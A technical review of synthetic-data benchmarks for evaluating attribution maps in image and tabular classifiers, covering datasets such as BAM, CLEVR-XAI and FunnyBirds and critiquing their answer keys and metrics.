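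Clark and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the lightness of whole images. They took 30,000 photographs of animals or vehicles and split each into hue, lightness and saturation channels. In one version of the dataset, they made lightness predict the class by darkening half of the animal images and lightening half of the vehicle images. Networks trained on this version relied heavily on lightness, with an AUC of 0.968 on similar test images but only 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class.

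All the methods except Deconvolution gave the lightness channel more attribution in lightened images and less in darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned to use lightness. The gap was wider for networks that had learned to use it, especially with LRP-αβ. Deconvolution came closer to the desired behavior, giving the channel extra attribution in both darkened and lightened images, and only for networks trained on the uneven data.

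All of these networks had the same simple type of architecture, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures might behave differently. In *XAI-TRIS*, which compared three architectures on artificial images, attribution methods often did not significantly outperform edge filters or random maps.

### Lesions and tags in medical scans

Clark and colleagues warn that artificial lesions in medical images can make attribution methods look better than they are, because the lesions stand out. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*, partly addressed this by giving lesions to both classes. They drew three to five light patches on each brain scan, from a collection of about 1,000 healthy adults, and trained networks to tell round patches from irregular ones. They measured roundness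 by comparing a patch of area $A$ and perimeter $p$ with a circle:

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

Round lesions had to score above 0.8 for roundness and irregular ones below 0.4, on a scale where a circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. Because the classes differed by lesion shape, a model could not classify a scan just by detecting a lesion.

Medical datasets are often small, so engineers commonly start from a network already trained on another task. Oliveira and colleagues compared two pretrained versions of the VGG-16 network, one trained to classify everyday photographs from ImageNet and the other to tell male from female brain scans. They retrained between one and all five blocks of layers on the lesions, then scored the attribution maps by rank accuracy, using the lesion locations as ground truth.

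All the networks except those with the least retraining were over 90 per cent accurate. The ImageNet networks were more accurate, but their maps matched the lesions less well when only one or two blocks had been retrained. Among networks of similar accuracy, those first trained on brain scans gave better maps with every method. Some maps from the ImageNet networks also showed patterns unrelated to the lesions. With Deconvolution, the highest scores formed a regular grid over the brain.

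Scores varied widely from scan to scan, even among the 2,371 scans that every network classified correctly. Oliveira and colleagues see a high risk that a doctor would misinterpret an individual map. However, part of the variation may come from the answer key, which includes every lesion. All the lesions in a scan have the same type of shape, so a network needs only one to classify it. If it used one of four equal-sized lesions, a correct map would cover only a quarter of the expected region. Erasing the lesions one at a time would show how many the network used.

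Results from photographs may not carry over to scans. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) report systematic failures of common attribution tools on brain images and call for separate validation in each field.

A planted tag can also help to predict a disease that the experimenter did not choose. *Attri-Net* (2024), like *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023), planted cues in chest X-rays. It added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart and trained a classifier that produces its own explanations. The text was clearly visible in the classifier's overall explanation for an enlarged heart and faintly visible in the one for oedema (excess fluid), although the tag had not been added for that condition. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag helped to predict both. A tester who treated the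 tag as irrelevant to oedema would have marked a correct explanation as wrong.

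## Objects pasted onto backgrounds, and image grids

In Clark and colleagues' experiments, attribution maps highlighted a conspicuous watermark even when it carried no information. Composite images can separate conspicuousness from importance. The experimenter cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another, so each image has two labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom". One network learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene. The dog is equally conspicuous in both tasks, but only naming the object requires it.

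### One image, two labels

Yang and Kim (2019) introduced a dataset called BAM in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They took objects from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another collection, MiniPlaces. BAM pairs each of ten object classes with each of ten scene classes and has 1,000 images per pair, or 100,000 in total. They left out any scene that already contained an object from one of the ten classes.

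They then removed one part of the image at a time and measured each network's accuracy. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Each network fails without its own part of the image and does slightly better without the other part.

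The first of BAM's three measures compares the two networks. Let $g_c(f, x)$ be the average attribution in region $c$ of image $x$, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1, and let $G_c(f)$ be the mean of $g_c$ over correctly classified images. With $c$ as the area of the object, $f_o$ as the object classifier and $f_s$ as the scene classifier, the model contrast score is

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_o) - G_c(f_s)$$

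No one knows how much attribution a dog should get in absolute terms, but it should get more for the network trained to identify it than for the other network. The comparison also gives a contrast score of zero to two kinds of useless method. One assigns zero to every pixel, which would do well on a test that only required low scores for irrelevant objects. The other is an edge filter, which highlights the dog equally for both networks.

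The subtraction hides errors that are the same for both networks. A method that gives the dog 0.9 in one network and 0.6 in the other gets the same contrast as one that gives it 0.3 and 0, although the first would mislead an engineer who had only the scene classifier. The contrast also depends on scale, since halving all the scores halves it. Grad-CAM's smooth maps can cover a whole object with high values, while a gradient map with a few extreme pixels has a low average everywhere. Grad-CAM could therefore score higher even if both methods put the same share of their attribution on the object.

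The input dependence rate uses only the scene classifier. It is the share of images in which the object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers:

$$\mathrm{IDR} = \Pr\big[g_c(f_s, x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f_s, x_{\text{without}})\big]$$

The justification is that this network performs better when the object is removed, so the scenery it covered must be more useful to the network than the object. Choosing a region at random gives about 50 per cent.

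For the input independence rate, Yang and Kim start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels until adding it to a scene hardly changes any of the network's outputs. In one example, the outputs moved by 0.2, compared with a total size of 31.9, and the addition still looked like a dog. Let $a$ be the region's average attribution before the addition and $a'$ its average attribution afterwards. The rate is the share of images in which the attribution changes by less than a fraction $t$, which they set at 10 per cent:

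$$\mathrm{IIR} = \Pr\big[\,|a' - a| < t\,a\,\big]$$

Yang and Kim tested the gradient, several related methods, and Grad-CAM. They also computed the contrast score for TCAV, which scores a concept such as "dog" instead of pixels.

| Measure | Comparison | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast score | Two networks, same image | TCAV best, then Grad-CAM, then SmoothGrad |
| Input dependence rate | One network, with and without the object | Grad-CAM and gradient best |
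| Input independence rate | One network, with and without a dog that leaves the output unchanged | Grad-CAM and gradient best; most others gave the dog much more attribution in over 80% of images |

The plain gradient did well on the second and third measures but had a low contrast score. A method that gives objects little attribution in any network would produce the same pattern. Yang and Kim designed the measures to catch false positives, so they do not directly penalise a method for missing something important.

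The input independence rate can also reject a correct attribution. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two numbers, one for the scene and one for the dog. If the scene's value is 1 and there is no dog, the output is 1 and the scene gets all the credit. Adding a dog with a value of 1 leaves the output unchanged, but by the Shapley definition the two should now share the credit equally, so the dog's attribution should rise from 0 to 0.5.

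Yang and Kim also varied how informative the dog was. They trained ten scene classifiers, with a dog in every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog became less useful for identifying the scene as more classes contained it, and useless once all ten did. They tested the effect on bamboo forests, the class that had dogs in training for every network. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points for the first six networks, and changed it by at most 2 points for the other four.

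The contrast scores of TCAV and Grad-CAM followed these accuracy drops most closely. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the dog's edges stayed visible in its maps throughout. Yang and Kim describe the dog's importance as declining gradually, but the accuracies look more like a single step between the sixth and seventh networks, so a high correlation with the accuracies mainly shows that a method can distinguish networks that use the dog from networks that don't.

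### Birds on sky and dogs in a bamboo forest

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made the background predict the object by pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97 per cent accurate on skies and forests with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background.

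Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two answer keys, using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The first key assigned all the attribution to the background and none to the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on this key, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second key was the first one multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second key, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a misleading background.

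The second key is weak evidence for this conclusion because it comes partly from the method under test. A high score shows that the map of the background changes little when an animal appears in front of it, which could also be true of a wrong map. VarGrad, one of the two methods that almost failed on the first key, scored highest on the second.

Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. The 97 per cent result therefore shows that the network can be accurate using only the background, but not that it ignores the animal. A map that divided its attribution between the two might be correct, yet it would score lower under the first answer key.

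The same ambiguity affects later work that reuses this design. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) rebuilt a network with a known misleading background to compare explanation methods. In one example, integrated gradients highlighted both the object and the background, while a smoothed and squared version highlighted the blue sky. The paper describes the second method as more promising for finding such faults. But if the network used both the object and the background, as the one trained by Zhou and colleagues could, integrated gradients gave the more accurate map.

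This objection mostly does not apply to BAM's main comparison. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene contains no information about the object label, and a network that used only the scene would be right 10 per cent of the time. The object classifier is right on 91.1 per cent of ordinary composites, so it must use the object in some way. Zhou and colleagues rightly point out that BAM's removal checks use unfamiliar images, such as objects on plain grey, on which a network might fail for other reasons, but this conclusion does not depend on those checks. The objection does apply to the series with the dogs, because the scene there still determines the label. At least 75 per cent of the bamboo forests were still classified correctly without the dog, so the networks that used the dog relied on it only partly.

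Both datasets have a second problem. Cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole, and Zhou and colleagues note that the surrounding background then reveals what was there. A map that highlights everything except the dog could mean that the network recognises the dog by its outline. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports a clear case with a picture of a spider on its web. After the spider was digitally painted out, a network correctly labelled the remaining patches "spider web". When the area where the spider had been was also blocked out, the network labelled the background patches "garden spider", even though the picture no longer contained a spider.

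BAM's removal check does not rule this out, because it restores the original scene and leaves no hole. So some attribution just outside the object could be correct. The contrast score is less affected by this problem than a fixed answer key, because it only requires the object to get more attribution in one network than in the other.

### What people made of the maps

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling networks that recognise dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend each network for sale. These were the median ratings for a normal network and for one that relied on the background:

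| Method | Normal network | Background-reliant network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With integrated gradients, the median participant did not distinguish between the two networks. The difference was clear with the other methods, but ratings of the faulty network varied widely and some people still recommended it. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part of the image they had expected.

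They were firmer about networks with other faults, such as training on wrong labels, which had median ratings of 1 or 2, but they mostly cited the networks' wrong predictions rather than the maps. Predictions are little help in detecting reliance on a misleading background, because the network can be right as long as the background stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people can judge dog breeds for themselves and might depend more on maps in a field they don't know.

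### Whether attribution to the background is a bad sign

Participants who distrusted a highlighted background were applying the common rule that a sound classifier relies on the object. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule on computer-generated pictures of 82 kinds of German traffic sign. In three of the six datasets, each sign appeared in its most likely setting, such as countryside for a wildlife warning. In the other three, the backgrounds were random. Within each group, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

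The researchers trained three types of network on each dataset and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. In 15 of 18 comparisons, this share was lower for the network trained on realistic backgrounds than for the one trained on random backgrounds, as the rule would suggest. With SHAP, the differences were at most 0.026. For one network and the frontal camera view, the share was 0.633 with realistic backgrounds and 0.659 with random ones. With Grad-CAM, the differences were as large as 0.128, but two of the three exceptions also occurred with this method.

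Limiting the task to signs of a single shape had a larger effect on the SHAP results, raising the share on the sign by 0.027 to 0.080 even though the backgrounds were still realistic. Sielemann and colleagues suggest that a network that has to distinguish triangles from circles needs the background to detect where the sign ends. This fits the problem of the dog-shaped hole, since an outline belongs to both the object and its surroundings. But the single-shape networks also had only 25 signs to learn instead of 82, so the shape may not explain the whole increase.

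They conclude that attribution to the background is not in itself a sign of overfitting, and that networks can benefit from using the background when the same backgrounds occur in deployment. On realistic test images, however, training on realistic backgrounds improved accuracy by at most about 0.04 percentage points. The attribution results come from one trained network per condition, so their narrow error margins reflect variation between images, not between training runs. The more useful result is that about a third of the SHAP attribution fell outside the sign even for a network trained on random backgrounds. An engineer could not tell from such a map whether the cause was a shortcut, the sign's outline or the coarse 32-pixel patches used to compute the map.

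### Grids of photographs

Another approach leaves the photographs intact and places several side by side. The experimenter can use an existing network without retraining it, and needs only a label for each photograph instead of an outline of each object. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, made mosaics of four images, two from a target class and two from other classes, in random positions. They asked each method to explain the target class. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target images:

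$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R(\text{img}_1) + R(\text{img}_2)}{R(\text{mosaic})}$$

Here $R$ is the sum of positive attributions in an area. The score expected by chance is 0.5. A method can highlight the grass around a cat without penalty, because the whole photograph of the cat counts as correct. As a check, Arias-Duart and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for a trained network and for one with random weights. The average Focus was 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for the random one.

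These are the averages for the VGG-16 network on two of their four datasets:

| Method | Dogs and cats | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.97 | not tested |
| LRP | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.54 |

A correct attribution method can still get a low score. In one mosaic, Grad-CAM's explanation for "peacock" highlighted the head of an iguana, where a round scale resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus was 0.49, but the scale may really have raised the network's score for "peacock". Arias-Duart and colleagues search low-scoring mosaics for such confusions in the network. This search assumes that the attribution method is reliable, which the score was supposed to test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* adds measures that also use negative attributions,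 which should fall on the images from other classes, but the iguana would cause the same problem for these measures.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, 2022) removed the ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each of four photographs passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification output. The other three photographs cannot affect that output, so any attribution to them is wrong. The researchers also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling the class whether or not the network uses it.

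Grad-CAM failed this test by highlighting both corners. The gradient is zero in the disconnected corner, but Grad-CAM weights each learned pattern by its average gradient over the whole image, which is not zero. Layer-CAM, a related method that skips the averaging, did not make this error. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, also gave attribution to disconnected photographs, because they often shared a mask with the one that affected the output.

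Gradient methods scored nearly perfectly on DiFull because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, even if the network's weights are random. DiFull can therefore expose a faulty method, but a high score doesn't show that a method is good. Rao and colleagues also acknowledge that DiFull does not test whether the attribution falls in the right place within the correct photograph.

On ordinary grids, where all four photographs can affect the output, the gradient methods' positive attributions were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. Rao and colleagues found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage came from computing attributions at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. When they applied integrated gradients at that layer too, the two methods performed about equally well. The gap between them in the Focus results may have the same cause.

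Smoothing the attributions also helped. On a VGG network, pixel-level integrated gradients outperformed Grad-CAM after smoothing with a window 257 pixels wide, which is wider than each 224-pixel photograph in the grid. A window that wide suits a test in which the correct region is a quarter of the image, but it would spread the attribution for a small timestamp far beyond its edges.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele extended the tests to deeper networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) and found that LRP did best overall on ordinary grids. Its result depended heavily on how strongly it was set to favour positive contributions over negative ones. The best version passed back only positive contributions, and Rao and colleagues note that this suits a score that counts only positive attribution.

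## Rendered scenes with removable parts

Cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole, and a network may recognise the dog from the hole. Rendering the scene by computer avoids this problem. The rendering program tracks which object each pixel belongs to, so it can produce an exact mask. It can also draw the scene again without the dog, including whatever was behind it. The tester can then compare the network's outputs for two complete pictures that differ in one object.

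### Questions about coloured shapes

Arras and colleagues used the masks but not the redrawing. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, contains 10,000 scenes of three to ten spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a picture and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so one picture can have several answer keys, and a method can't do well just by highlighting whatever stands out. Arras and colleagues made the masks by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and every object in a different colour.

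They trained a network that compares pairs of places in the image, and it answered 98.2 per cent of the single-object questions correctly. They then compared ten attribution methods, listing one variant of LRP separately. The table gives the average share of attribution that fell on the object each question asked about, counting only questions the network answered correctly.

| Method | All single-object questions | Colour questions only |
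|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Excitation Backprop (LRP variant) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Guided backpropagation times Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.09 |

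The ranking depends heavily on settings that Arras and colleagues tuned against the masks. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as its baseline. With the usual black baseline it scored 0.27, below the plain gradient. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend.

Arras and colleagues point out that the random-weights check of 2018 gave the opposite results for several methods. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed that check, and guided backpropagation failed it. The two results for Grad-CAM are compatible, since a map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong place. The results for guided backpropagation are harder to reconcile, because it put 58 per cent of its attribution on the right object, which means the attribution must have depended on the question, at least in this network.

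The benchmark assumes that a network with the right answer used the object in question. The colour questions test this, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself, and the scores hardly changed. So the network must use the object, but it may use other things too. To find the tiny cyan sphere, it might estimate size by comparing the sphere with its neighbours, since objects close to the camera look larger than distant ones. Attribution to a neighbour would then be correct but would count as an error. This matters most for integrated gradients, which lost most of its points to attribution on other objects. Arras and colleagues also concede that the masks leave out shadows, which could help to identify a shape. Redrawing the scene without a neighbour or a shadow would show whether the network uses it.

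### Birds with exchangeable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth based their test in *FunnyBirds* (2023) on redrawing images. Their cartoon bird has five exchangeable parts, with a choice of 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. These make 2,592 combinations, of which they chose 50 at random as species. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects.

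A bird without a beak would be out of distribution for a network trained only on complete birds. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed up to five randomly chosen parts from the birds in half of the training images. If several species match the remaining parts, the training label gives each of them equal probability.

The importance of a part is the drop in the network's output for the correct species after the part's removal. Suppose the output for a complete bird is 10:

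| Part | Output without it | Drop | Attribution on the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Tail | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Beak | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Feet | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Eyes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 8 |

The attribution map puts the tail ahead of the wings and the eyes ahead of the feet, but otherwise has the right order. The rank correlation $\rho$ between the last two columns is 0.8. Hesse and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1 and average it over the test images:

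$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

This bird would score 0.9. A score of 0.5 means no correlation. They call this single-deletion score correctness.

To test completeness, they use a threshold to turn the map into a list of important parts. Keeping only the listed parts should preserve the prediction, and removing them should change it. The list should also contain a set of parts sufficient to identify the species. It loses points for including any part or background object whose removal lowers the output by less than 5 per cent, such as the eyes in the example. To test contrastivity, they explain the outputs for two wrong species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird, and check that each map favours the pair that its species shares.

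The overall score is the mean of correctness, completeness and contrastivity. RISE is the method that hides random areas, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches.

| Method | Overall, VGG-16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT-B/16 | Correctness, VGG-16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
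| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

LIME scored only about 0.3 overall, but this is unfair. Hesse and colleagues treated its maps as binary, with no ranking of parts, and entered zeros for correctness and contrastivity, even though LIME produces a coefficient for each patch. Its completeness of 0.86 to 0.91 was close to that of integrated gradients.

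The highest overall score, 0.90, went to BagNet, a network that classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches. Correctness was low throughout, and even the best result, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58. Hesse and colleagues conclude that attribution methods tend to find the important areas but can't reliably rank them, or that one number per area is too simple a description of the network.

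### What removing one part can miss

The design of the birds may also help explain the low correlations. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible part combinations are species, so four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If the tail is missing, the chance that no other species shares the remaining four parts is about 86 per cent, and if the eyes are missing it is about 96 per cent. In those cases the training label is still the original species alone, so a well-trained network should make the same confident prediction without the part. Its raw output does drop when the part is removed, but training does little to make these drops large or to rank them in any particular order.

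In an extreme case, suppose the tail or the wings alone can keep the output at 10, and removing both lowers it to 2. Removing either one has no effect, so the answer key gives both an importance of zero, and a map that highlights them loses points for distraction. The Shapley value would give each of them 4. *TempShap* (2026) measured a milder version of the problem in forecasts from two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing the copies one at a time accounted for about half of their joint value. The opposite error occurs when a network needs both parts. Removing either one then lowers the output by the full 8, so the importances add up to 16, twice the drop from removing both.

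Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the parts as if they acted separately. They argue that a map with one number per part needs a simplified answer key, since the only complete account of the network is the network itself. This is reasonable, but the simplification favours some methods. A method that removed each part in turn and reported the drop would get a perfect correctness score by construction. RISE, the closest to this in the table, had the best correctness on the transformer but not on the other two networks, perhaps because it hides coarse areas instead of redrawing the bird.

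The choice of answer key still matters because two 2026 papers, *ConEx* and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use the FunnyBirds scores to evaluate new attribution methods.

### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues carried the design to three other kinds of data in September 2026. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, dropping three species that differed from others only in colour. For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded the distance of every point from the centre, which gave up to 1,251 values. For tables, they used three features that run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with a label of 1 when

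$$0.5\sin\frac{\pi x_1}{2} + 0.25\sin\frac{\pi x_2}{2} + 0.125\sin\frac{\pi x_3}{2} > 0.6$$

They tested nine methods, though not all on every kind of data. T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series and has two variants. LORE fits simple decision rules near the input. The table gives the similarity between each method's attributions and the effects of the interventions, where 1 is a perfect match. The last row gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

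| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| SHAP (sampled) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| T-SHAP, regions | – | 0.39 | – |
| T-SHAP, windows | – | 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |
| *Classifier's F1* | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

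On silhouettes, the ranking depends on the metric. LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC, 0.93, while the gradient is at chance with 0.50. LIME's patches separate the bird from the empty background, which is enough for a high AUC even if LIME assigns importance to the wrong parts. The ground truth is also weaker than in the original FunnyBirds, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove a part by turning its pixels black. Removing an eye therefore leaves a black hole in the head, whereas the FunnyBirds program would draw the part of the head behind the eye.

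The time-series classifier is weak, with an F1 of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reply that interventions reveal what a model uses even if it is often wrong, which is right by the model-reliance standard. But a weak classifier may respond only slightly to every part, and small accidental differences would then decide which part counts as most important. Removing a wing also shortens the outline, which would shift later points to earlier time steps. RISE's lead is therefore weak evidence that it would also lead on more accurate models. SHAP's near-zero score may be due to its setup, which treated every time step as a separate feature and used a small set of reference series.

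The gradient's score of 0.98 on tables follows almost directly from the definition of importance. The intervention lowers a feature by 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.01 times the gradient. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = x_3 = 0.5$, the first feature contributes 0.5 to a total of about 0.77, and setting it to zero would change the label. Yet the sine curve is flat at that point, so lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the total by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for $x_2$. If the network's output rises smoothly with the total, $x_2$ is about 45 times as important as $x_1$ in the answer key. Integrated gradients starts from zero and would give $x_1$ much more credit. Its score is lower because it measures a different kind of importance, so the tabular results are no reason to prefer the gradient in general.

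### Small shapes in crowded scenes

The *Where's Waldo?* dataset in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* tests Grad-CAM and related methods, whose coarse maps may cover far more than a small object. The dataset's shapes vary randomly in colour, rotation, size and position, and some are very small. The test images have different backgrounds from the training images, and all four networks were about 99 per cent accurate, so they must have used the shapes.

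The paper applies ten attribution methods, mainly to find out which metrics can be trusted on photographs, where no mask is available. It calculates how closely each metric follows the true match between map and mask. Average Drop, a widely used metric, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and measures the fall in the class probability, so a useless map of all ones gets a perfect score. ROAD, which removes pixels in order of attribution and blends the gaps into their surroundings, did better. A new metric, ARCC, did best. It combines ROAD with measures of the map's consistency and of how little of the image it covers.

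ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well when the paper repeated the comparison with the FunnyBirds score as the standard. That score comes from removing parts, which gives ROAD an advantage. The *Where's Waldo?* masks don't depend on removal, so they are the better test of these metrics.

These results do not show how badly an ordinary Grad-CAM map does on a small shape, because the paper took its maps from an early stage of each network, where the grid is finer, instead of from the last convolutional layer. The paper also proposes RefineCAM, which multiplies maps from early and late layers so that only pixels highlighted in all of them remain. It tested RefineCAM using ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, not the masks. RefineCAM raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer. Multiplying maps also makes them smaller,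 which ARCC rewards, so some of the gains may not reflect better attributions.

### From drawings to photographs

Hesse and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their findings appear to carry over to real data, because more realistic backgrounds and textured parts had made little difference to the results. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) ran a stronger test in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, applying the single-deletion score to ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 16 patches and blanked out one at a time. They first trained the network further with one random patch missing from half of the images, so that its training data would include such images.

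They also ran the FunnyBirds version of the test on the same type of network, a ResNet-50. The table shows those results converted to ordinary rank correlations so that the two columns have the same scale.

| Method | Birds, one part removed | Photographs, one patch removed |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients, random baseline | 0.12 | 0.26 |
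| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Across the 19 methods and variants with both scores, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.67. A method that does well on the birds is likely to do fairly well on photographs, but the bird scores don't reliably predict the best method or the best baseline. The agreement also doesn't validate the single-deletion standard, because both tests use it. BagNet reached 0.80 on photographs, far above the rest, but the standard suits it unusually well because the network adds up evidence from small patches, so removing one patch removes little beyond that patch's own contribution.

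The additional training also affected the result. Grad-CAM ranked first on photographs without it, but fell behind integrated gradients with a random baseline when it was included. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage had come from the network's response to unfamiliar images.

Results may also not carry over between types of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* finds that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for vision transformers, and Grad-CAM's overall score on the birds fell from 0.86 on VGG-16 to 0.66 on the transformer. *FunnyNodules* (2025) introduces artificial lung nodules with adjustable features and states that results on them do not transfer directly to real scans, because the features are not medically valid.

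*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) presents more realistic images, in pairs that differ in one object or one detail of a bird. The paper uses the pairs to test sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. The pairs could also test attribution maps, as long as removing the object leaves no trace in the rest of the picture.

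## Synthetic tables and hand-built networks

A table has no background to fill in when a feature is removed, unlike a rendered image of a bird, which a program can redraw without the wings. If a bank's model requires an income for every applicant, a tester still has to enter a number to find out what the model would predict without the income. One common version of the Shapley value uses the model's average output over all the incomes that an otherwise identical applicant might have. On real data, this average is largely guesswork because few applicants match on every other column.

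Drawing the table from a known distribution solves this problem. Suppose the columns follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the tester knows the values of the columns in $K$ but not those in $U$. The unknown columns then also follow a normal distribution, with

$$\mu_{U|K} = \mu_U + \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}(x_K - \mu_K), \qquad \Sigma_{U|K} = \Sigma_{UU} - \Sigma_{UK}\Sigma_{KK}^{-1}\Sigma_{KU}$$

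For a linear model, the average output follows directly from the first formula. For a neural network, the tester draws many values for $U$ from their known distribution and averages the outputs, which leaves some sampling error. Computing the Shapley value requires such an average for every subset of columns. A table with 20 columns has about a million subsets, so exact values are practical only for narrow tables.

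### Two Shapley values for one prediction

The tester still has to decide whether the known columns should influence the missing ones. Suppose a table has two columns, income and rent, and a model scores loan applicants by income alone, so $f(x) = x_1$. Both columns have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An applicant has an income of 1 and a rent of 2.

Marginal Shapley values, also called interventional, draw a missing column from its overall distribution. Conditional Shapley values, also called observational, draw it from the values that go with the known columns. The model's expected output is then:

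| Known columns | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Rent | 0 | 1.6 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. People who pay a rent of 2 have an expected income of $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. Averaged over the two orders of revealing the columns, the marginal value is 0 for rent and 1 for income. The conditional value is $\tfrac12[(1.6 - 0) + (1 - 1)] = 0.8$ for rent and 0.2 for income, so the unused column gets four times as much credit as the one the model uses.

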